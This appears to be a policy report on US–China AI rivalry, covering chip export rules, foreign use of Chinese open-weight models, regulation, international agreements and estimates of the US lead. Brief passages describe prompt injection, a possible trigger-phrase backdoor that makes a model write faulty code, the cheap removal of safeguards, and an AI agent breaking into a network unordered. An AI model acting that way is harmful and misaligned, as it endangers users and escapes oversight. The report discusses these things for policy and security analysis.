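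President Trump has been trying to keep relations with China calm. The bureau released the rule as he was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, who is due to visit the United States in December. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained about the delay. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, although the Commerce Department has to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If the departments still disagree, companies may find licensing decisions hard to predict.

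Congress is a stronger source of support for the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*). A president who traded it away in talks with Xi would face opposition from members of both parties. If the Senate also passed the bill, the power to control rented chips would have a clearer basis in law, though officials would still decide how strictly to use it.

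### Replacing rented chips

The labs differ greatly in how well they could manage without foreign data centres. Moonshot is probably the most exposed of those discussed here, because it relied on rented chips for its best model and has no large business to pay for a slower alternative. ByteDance has more foreign capacity at stake but also far more money. Meituan trains on Chinese chips, so it would hardly be affected. Sun thinks DeepSeek is better placed than Moonshot or Z.ai, because it has worked on efficiency and has used Huawei's chips for some of its training and inference.

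A researcher on the same Bloomberg programme estimated that China's domestic AI compute comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips. The rule does not remove any of these chips, but labs already use them heavily, and the best are scarce. The researcher put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 10 per cent, against 70 per cent for the United States, so labs that lose foreign clusters will be competing for a fairly small domestic supply.

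Huawei cannot yet make enough training chips to cover the shortfall. The new rule may also slow other Chinese chip designers, because it leaves them fewer ways to show a foreign factory that no US licence is needed to make their advanced chips. Sun expects the gap in training to widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips.

Alibaba has said it will train its next generation of models on chips made in China. It has more experience with frontier models than Meituan, so the result should give a better idea of what Chinese chips can do. If the models arrive on time and are about as strong as their rivals, losing rented chips will matter less than Moonshot fears, at least for companies that can afford enough Chinese chips.

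## Chinese open-weight models in use abroad

A growing number of foreign companies use models from Chinese labs, though the labs themselves get many of their chips from foreign companies. Alibaba's Qwen models have more adapted versions on Hugging Face than any other model family. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the highest-scoring open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. The influence Alibaba and Moonshot gain from foreign use depends on what they release with a model and what they withhold.

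### What a download includes

Many people can run a small open-weight model themselves, but few can run a large one. Qwen comes in many sizes, including a version with 3 billion parameters that takes up 3 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a laptop. At the same precision, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill the memory of 35 H800 chips. Most people who use K3 therefore pay Moonshot or a cloud company to run it for them.

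A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is safe from a sudden cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. For countries that cannot train a frontier model, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one of several hedges, along with negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional projects.

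The company can also keep its data on its own machines and train the model further for a particular job. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official releases from the two countries with 1,792 versions adapted by other developers. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. This somewhat overstates how good the adapted versions are, because the best of a large group will do well partly by luck, and some developers may have trained for the tests.

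The developer keeps the training data, most of its know-how and the next version. A user can adjust K3 but could not rebuild it or produce K4. Published weights also lack much of what customers buy from a company like OpenAI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the model's tools, search systems, computing capacity, the software that manages the model's work, and promises about security and reliability. A bank that downloads K3 has no supplier to hold liable when something goes wrong.

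### Kimi K3 as a product

DeepSeek's R1 cost about 96 per cent less per token than OpenAI's o1-preview, but Moonshot later priced K3 fairly close to the leading American models. The figures below come from Taboga. The last column gives the cost of running all the tests in an Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Price per million tokens of output | Tokens per second | Cost of the full test suite |
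|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

K3 came third on the index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its price per token understates its cost, because it wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model to finish the tests. Its output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the whole suite cost only 29 per cent less. K3 was also the slowest model in Taboga's comparison. A customer who mainly wanted low prices would have done better with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

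Moonshot's shortage of chips after the release hurt its own sales more than it slowed the spread of K3, because once Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could sell access from their own data centres. These competing hosts also limit what Moonshot can charge, since customers can buy the same model elsewhere if its price rises far above the cost of renting the chips.

K3 seems to have threatened other Chinese start-ups the most. Z.ai's shares fell 35 per cent between 15 and 17 July and MiniMax's fell 17 per cent, while Alibaba and Tencent each lost about 1 per cent. Taboga cautions that other news affected prices on those days, but the pattern makes sense because Z.ai and MiniMax sell similar models and have no large shopping or games business to rely on.

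### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025, according to figures Luong cites from the ATOM project, which tracks open models. In a month-long count at the end of that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. Developers were also uploading adapted versions of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate for American ones. The most popular model was a small video-captioning program that ByteDance had built on a Qwen model.

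Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a large one once may serve millions of people with it. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models, gives a more direct measure. Taboga's estimates are in trillions of tokens a week:

| Week beginning | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | All other models | Share of the four US labs |
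|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64 per cent |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62 per cent |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23 per cent |

Nearly all of the shift came in the first half of 2026. The other models include American open-weight models and models from third countries as well as Chinese ones. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch models, whereas large companies using Claude or GPT often buy directly from the developer. The four American labs' traffic still nearly tripled in those six months.

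In 2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter, and open ones cost $0.23. At those prices, the July traffic would have brought about $25 million a week to the four American labs and about $10 million to everyone else. The American labs would have received about 70 per cent of the spending on 23 per cent of the traffic.

The most quoted figure for American use is that 80 per cent of US start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong traces it to a rough estimate by one partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it shows that the practice is common among the start-ups this investor sees, but little more.

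### American companies that build on them

Two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, questioned three US companies as part of an investigation: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

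IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

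Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Free use makes the models attractive, but it also means that Alibaba gets no income from one of its best-known American users, though it gains a reputation and a large number of engineers who know how to work with Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), published by DIGITIMES, points out that American labs accuse Chinese ones of copying while prominent American developers build products on Chinese models.

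In the report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to find than the equipment, because a developer can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

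Models are hard to trace, as the chairmen say, but they are easier to replace than the comparison with telecom equipment suggests. Carriers had to send workers to their towers, while DoorDash would mostly have to test another model and rewrite the software around it. DoorDash estimates that this would take six months, much less than the several years the chairmen expect removal to take nationally. The national estimate could still be right if many companies do not know which models their suppliers use.

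The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, having companies list the models inside their products, and supporting American open-weight models. Supporting American models would do the most to change what companies choose, since the chairmen found no American alternative with the same combination of price and performance. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it will raise American companies' costs. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban would force companies like DoorDash to pay for replacements.

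### Whether US controls encouraged open models

Jin and colleagues tested whether American restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards open AI. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can "fork" a project, which means making their own copy to work on. The researchers counted forks for five weeks before and after four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which funded American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

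Around these events, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the group the researchers associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group. That is about one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks in the Chinese group and one every 83 weeks in the American group. The difference was largest around the chip controls. The researchers also compared language-model repositories with other software to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub.

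The rise coincided with the US controls, but the controls may not have caused it. DeepSeek published its V3 report on 27 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last event, and would have attracted programmers to language-model code even without the controls. Comparing language models with other software cannot remove that effect, because V3 mattered mainly to people interested in language models. There were also only four events, and the periods around the first two overlap.

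The method of separating Chinese from American programmers is also crude. Jin and colleagues did not know where most users lived, so they assigned forks from the first 18 hours of the day to China and those from the last six to the United States. GitHub's public records normally use coordinated universal time, in which those 18 hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide increase would look three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one. The measured increase was 12 times as large, so the uneven split of hours probably does not explain the whole difference, but some of the "Chinese" programmers may have been in Germany or India.

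Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency after the 2022 controls, including ways to compress models, adapt them with fewer resources and run them on small devices. They compared the number of Chinese and American papers on these subjects. China was publishing more AI papers of every kind, which may account for part of the increase. It is still plausible that the controls prompted the shift, since they clearly shaped DeepSeek's work on V3.

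Researchers in the two countries mentioned Chinese open models in their papers at roughly similar rates, which suggests that they care more about how useful a model is than where it comes from. American patents, however, often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think company lawyers may be reluctant to name Chinese models, in which case patents would understate the models' commercial use. Timing could be another reason, because the US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after its filing, and many applications from the year after R1's release were not yet public in mid-2026.

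### What the weights carry with them

Chinese developers can apply political censorship in two ways. They can use a filter on their website to block questions or delete answers, and they can train the model to avoid a subject. A user who downloads the weights avoids the filter but still gets the trained behaviour. Further training can change that behaviour if the user knows what to look for.

The chairmen wrote in a letter to Airbnb that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. An assistant that helps guests change bookings will rarely have to discuss Taiwan, but a model that summarises news or helps students with history will.

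Luong reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Running a model on an American server keeps the data out of China but does not protect the data from an attacker who can easily trick the model into following hidden instructions.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results of tests that British and American government testers ran on K3's hacking ability in July 2026. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a test with 41 real software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results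 compare ability rather than safety.

Chinese open models improved quickly after that. According to the chairmen, an American developer had reported by September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen also say that removing such a model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

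Another concern is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A developer could, in principle, train a model to write faulty code only when it sees a particular phrase, which a tester would have to guess. Nobody seems to have shown that a Chinese lab has done this on purpose. Open weights help a little, since outsiders can examine and retrain the model, which they can't do with a closed one.

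### Why nobody can recall released weights

A downloaded model works without any contact with its developer. Moonshot could delete K3 from its website and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but every existing copy would still work. The Chinese government can give orders to Moonshot and Alibaba, but not to foreign users of their models, such as Airbnb. Even if a foreign government helped remove a model, officials would have to find private copies, including versions that other developers had renamed.

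Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company hosting its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but permanently gives up both powers when it releases the weights. The model's built-in safeguards may still discourage casual misuse. Commey also argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. The same reasoning applies to an American ban on Chinese weights, which would stop law-abiding companies but hardly affect a criminal group that already had a copy.

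In October 2026, Chinese officials published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and took comments until 15 November, although companies already have to register some transfers. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing therefore cannot do to K3's users what Washington did to Fable 5's users in June.

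Beijing can still control the export of future models. The draft rules would cover large models with more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10²⁶ training operations, or abilities in the world's top ten (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). DeepSeek's V4-Pro used only about a tenth of the training threshold. But a successor to K3 would probably exceed the size limit, as would Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and the top-ten test could cover almost any Chinese model that competes with the best American ones.

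The draft exempts access through apps, websites and APIs, so Chinese companies could keep selling access to models run on their own servers even if they could not publish the weights. This would suit a government that wanted foreign customers to depend on China, because it could later order the companies to cut those customers off.

So far, officials have not used the rules this way. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases and foreign licensing. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. But in July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed stricter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which might apply only to future models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed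 keeping the most sensitive frontier models out of public release or restricting them to domestic use.

### How long the influence could last

Chinese companies may stop releasing the weights of their best models before Beijing requires them to stop. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg. It had already kept some of its largest models closed, so the change is only partial. But Qwen became popular abroad largely because developers were free to adapt it, and those who want that freedom will have less reason to use a closed Alibaba model. The chairmen report that some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

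Companies have good reasons to close their models or charge for them, because training is getting more expensive and users like Airbnb pay nothing. The chairmen think China planned from the start to raise prices once its cheap models had made users dependent. They cite the Chinese government's call for an open-source system with "international influence". The government clearly wants Chinese models to spread, but it is hard to make customers dependent on a product they can keep using for free. If Alibaba charged Airbnb for a better Qwen, Airbnb could stay with the version it has.

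American companies also offer open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia has also published some of Nemotron's training data. It has a strong interest in free models from any country, since people need chips to run them. If one of these American families came close to the best Chinese models at a similar running cost, many American companies would probably switch. OpenRouter's customers changed which models they used within six months in 2026, and they could do so again.

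Government restrictions have mostly affected the public sector. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that July. A US bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. Rules that name a developer work well against an app that sends data to China but less well against open weights, since an agency's contractor may be running an adapted Qwen model under another name.

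How quickly old weights lose their value also depends on what they are used for. Airbnb could probably keep summarising support calls with its current Qwen models for years, even if Alibaba never released another. A company that sells a programming tool competes with the newest versions of Claude and GPT, so it would need to replace K3 within months, and it would take the best model available, whichever country it came from.

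## Who can set rules for both countries' labs

No single government can order both Moonshot and OpenAI to stop training a model. The Chinese government has authority over Chinese labs and the US government over American ones, so changing what labs in both countries do would take an agreement between the two governments, or control of something the labs in both countries want.

### Beijing's rules for its own labs

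China has regulated chatbots since August 2023, when the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", use training data from lawful sources and act against illegal content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

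A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a set that it should. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The tests mainly cover what a model tells the public, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass.

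The measures mainly control what Chinese users see, rather than what Chinese labs build, because they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek therefore does not have to register a model it is still training or uses only internally, however capable the model is. Airbnb does not have to register its copies of Qwen, which run on American servers.

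Officials also influence the labs through money and industrial targets. Chan says robots and other physical AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. The fund is about a fifth of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The State Council's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These policies reward companies for selling AI to factories and hospitals, but they do not prevent a privately funded lab from pursuing AGI.

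Beijing has stronger powers than these. It already decides which Nvidia chips companies may import and whether some of their staff may travel, and it could probably stop a training run in China within days. But no published rule requires a lab to ask permission before starting a training run.

### The European Union's reach

The European Union can regulate Chinese and US labs to some extent, because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

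By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below this threshold, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly on it, and xAI's Grok 4 is 50 times above it. The compute threshold is therefore more likely to cover American models than Chinese ones of similar ability, although the European Commission can also designate a model below it. A lab that dislikes the rules can stay out of Europe and keep training, and Europe is a less important market for a lab that gives its weights away.

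### The World AI Cooperation Organization

According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), China proposed its own international body on 26 July 2025. It published an action plan on global AI governance the same day. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among them.

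The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, not including the United States.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source work, promote global governance alongside the UN, and work with other organisations. None of these functions gives it the power to inspect or punish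 labs.

A council of all the members decides by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, if at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would carry a decision at a meeting of that size. China could in theory lose such a vote, but it could leave with a year's notice. Member states will pay most of the regular contributions, and the council can also accept money from companies and individuals.

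WAICO has hardly begun to work and does not seem to have made any rules. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first country to ratify it, in early November, when Xinhua reported that officials were still setting up the organisation. The July conference in Shanghai produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), but these were documents of the conference rather than of WAICO.

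Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles and shape discussions at the UN, where nobody is drafting an AI treaty. But the principles would apply only to members, and China is the only member with leading frontier labs. WAICO therefore could not limit OpenAI, and it could limit Chinese labs only if Beijing wanted it to.

WAICO's effect on the spread of Chinese AI could be larger. China's foreign ministry says the organization will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. If engineers and officials in 38 countries learn to work with Qwen and DeepSeek, and their governments adopt compatible technical standards, they will have more reason to stay with Chinese models. Members can still deal with Washington. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, signed the agreement and need US licences for many of the Nvidia chips they import.

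### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments and companies made several promises about AI between September and November 2026.

| Agreement | Governments | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China summit in Washington, September | United States and China | None | Regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | United States | American AI companies | Voluntary safety commitments, including internal controls and outside audits |
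| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six, including France and Canada, but neither the United States nor China | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| US–China meeting in Shenzhen, 19 November | United States and China | None | Human involvement in major military decisions |

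"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to implement the Accord by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors before the end of the year. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). American labs have therefore made more specific promises to their own government than to anyone abroad. Neither summit produced any commitment from a lab.

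The US–China talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides first discussed AI within their trade consultations in September, although the previous US administration had held separate AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. The White House announced the new dialogue and incident channel after President Xi's visit later that month. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government still calls it AI in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

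If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without anyone ordering it to, a quick warning through the incident channel might keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the governments have not explained which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. A warning also could not undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

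*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared test methods would be a practical first step, since neither country could enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without an agreed way to measure them. Both governments may hesitate, though, because shared methods would also give each side some insight into what the other's models can do.

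Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting was mostly about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The presidents agreed less on civilian AI. Xi called for safety coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

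Xi's position is partly self-interested. Global rules that slowed the leader would help China, which is in second place, and Beijing has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its labs. Xi may still be sincere, but Washington cannot learn much from his offer until the two sides discuss specific limits.

### What Chinese labs do about safety

Companies from both countries have signed the same voluntary safety commitments at least once. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The signatories promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made voluntary domestic commitments to set up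 safety teams and test their models for weaknesses.

American labs have generally published more about how they carry out such promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have detailed frameworks that link dangerous abilities to particular safeguards. In the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and the American companies xAI and Meta each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The grades are a year old and depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may understate the private work of labs that publish little. The grades suggest that three American labs were ahead of everyone else, not that American labs in general were more careful than Chinese ones.

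Moonshot has since removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor scored 33 per cent, so the change reduced the improvement by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48, and the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

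Removing data makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot monitor downloaded copies and users can easily remove its safeguards. If the model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it, which takes more skill and effort. However, a model that is good at programming can work out many attacks without that material, which probably explains why the score fell so little.

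### When only one side holds back

A pause by American labs would not bind Chinese labs. If Chinese labs kept working, the pause would reduce the American lead and might not delay dangerous AI by much. A pause by Chinese labs alone would have the same weakness. Bessent used a version of this argument in November, saying that US labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Companies face the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, though it had American competitors to worry about as well as Chinese ones.

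The same problem arises when a lab trains a dangerous model but withholds it. Commey models how long an attacker would then wait to get an equivalent model. The attacker may have several routes, such as theft, distillation or another country's release, each with its own yearly rate of success. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. For a capable attacker, Commey starts by assuming a total rate of 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years.

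As a made-up example, suppose American releases account for 0.4 of this rate, Chinese releases for another 0.4, and theft and everything else for 0.15. This split shows how heavily restraint on one side depends on the other.

| Who withholds dangerous models | Remaining rate per year | Attacker's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.95 | 1.05 years |
| One country's labs | 0.55 | 1.8 years |
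| Both countries' labs | 0.15 | 6.7 years |

If only one country restrains its labs, the delay is about nine months, and the second country joining adds almost five years. Each government therefore has much more reason to restrain its labs if it expects the other to do the same, and little reason to go first.

The calculation probably understates what American labs could achieve alone, because the routes are not fully independent. Chinese labs learn from American models and use American chips, so an American pause would also slow the Chinese route. But the more self-sufficient Chinese labs become, the more accurate the table will be.

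### Whether the two governments could verify a deal

State supervision of Chinese labs could make an agreement easier to reach. Washington would not have to bargain separately with Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, because Beijing could give all of them the same order. The US government can also act quickly, as it showed when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. If only a few companies on each side could train frontier models, inspectors would have few sites to visit.

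This argument is right about giving orders but weaker on checking whether labs follow them. A government that can order a lab to stop can also order it to continue in secret, and employees of an independent company might be more likely to expose a violation. The list of companies isn't very short either. At least nine Chinese companies build large models, and Meituan trained one of the largest within about a year of launching its first model.

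If the governments limited training compute, inspectors could verify a high limit much more easily than a low one. A two-month run of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of V4-Pro's, would need only about 30 racks of GB200 chips, which a country could hide in one building among many. To reach 10²⁶ in the same time, a lab would need about 21,000 chips in nearly 300 racks and a correspondingly large power supply. But a high limit would allow every Chinese model whose compute was estimated earlier, and more efficient training would let labs build stronger models without exceeding it.

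Inspectors would also need access to other countries, because Chinese labs rent chips abroad. The US rule of November 2026 could help, since it now requires data-centre owners to find out whether a large customer is Chinese. Beijing would want similar information about American labs, but the rule doesn't require anyone to provide it.

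## How large the US lead is and what it would decide

A government risks more by holding its labs back when a rival is close behind. Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese labs trail US labs range from a few weeks to about eight months, mostly because the people making them tested different things.

### Turning scores into months

Estimating the lead in months requires converting test scores into time. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale.

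On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 52 days when Moonshot first released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. It widened even though the model stayed the same, because a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a lab releases a better open-weight model.

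This method doesn't measure how much the leading score has risen since then. Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model on 3 December, had 368 points. If it had scored 500, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, because the method uses only the date when a closed model first reached 337. A small difference in score can also change the measured gap by months. Suppose one closed model scores 300 in January and the next scores 320 in May. In June, an open model with 299 points would be five months behind, while one with 301 would be one month behind.

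In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) average the gap over several releases, so their estimate depends less on any single one. They found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's own index. They compare this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months. The same 8 points can therefore mean four months or eight, depending on which period of American progress is used for comparison.

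The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, uses a more elaborate method. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. If *θ* is a model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of a task, the model's chance of solving the task is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its ability scale, every additional 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance. V4-Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

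### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek based its own estimate for V4-Pro on standard reasoning tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. So does *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry's 2026 study for Epoch. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long a person would take to do them.

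| Estimate | Date | Models behind | What the tests cover | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4-Pro | Standard reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
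| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |

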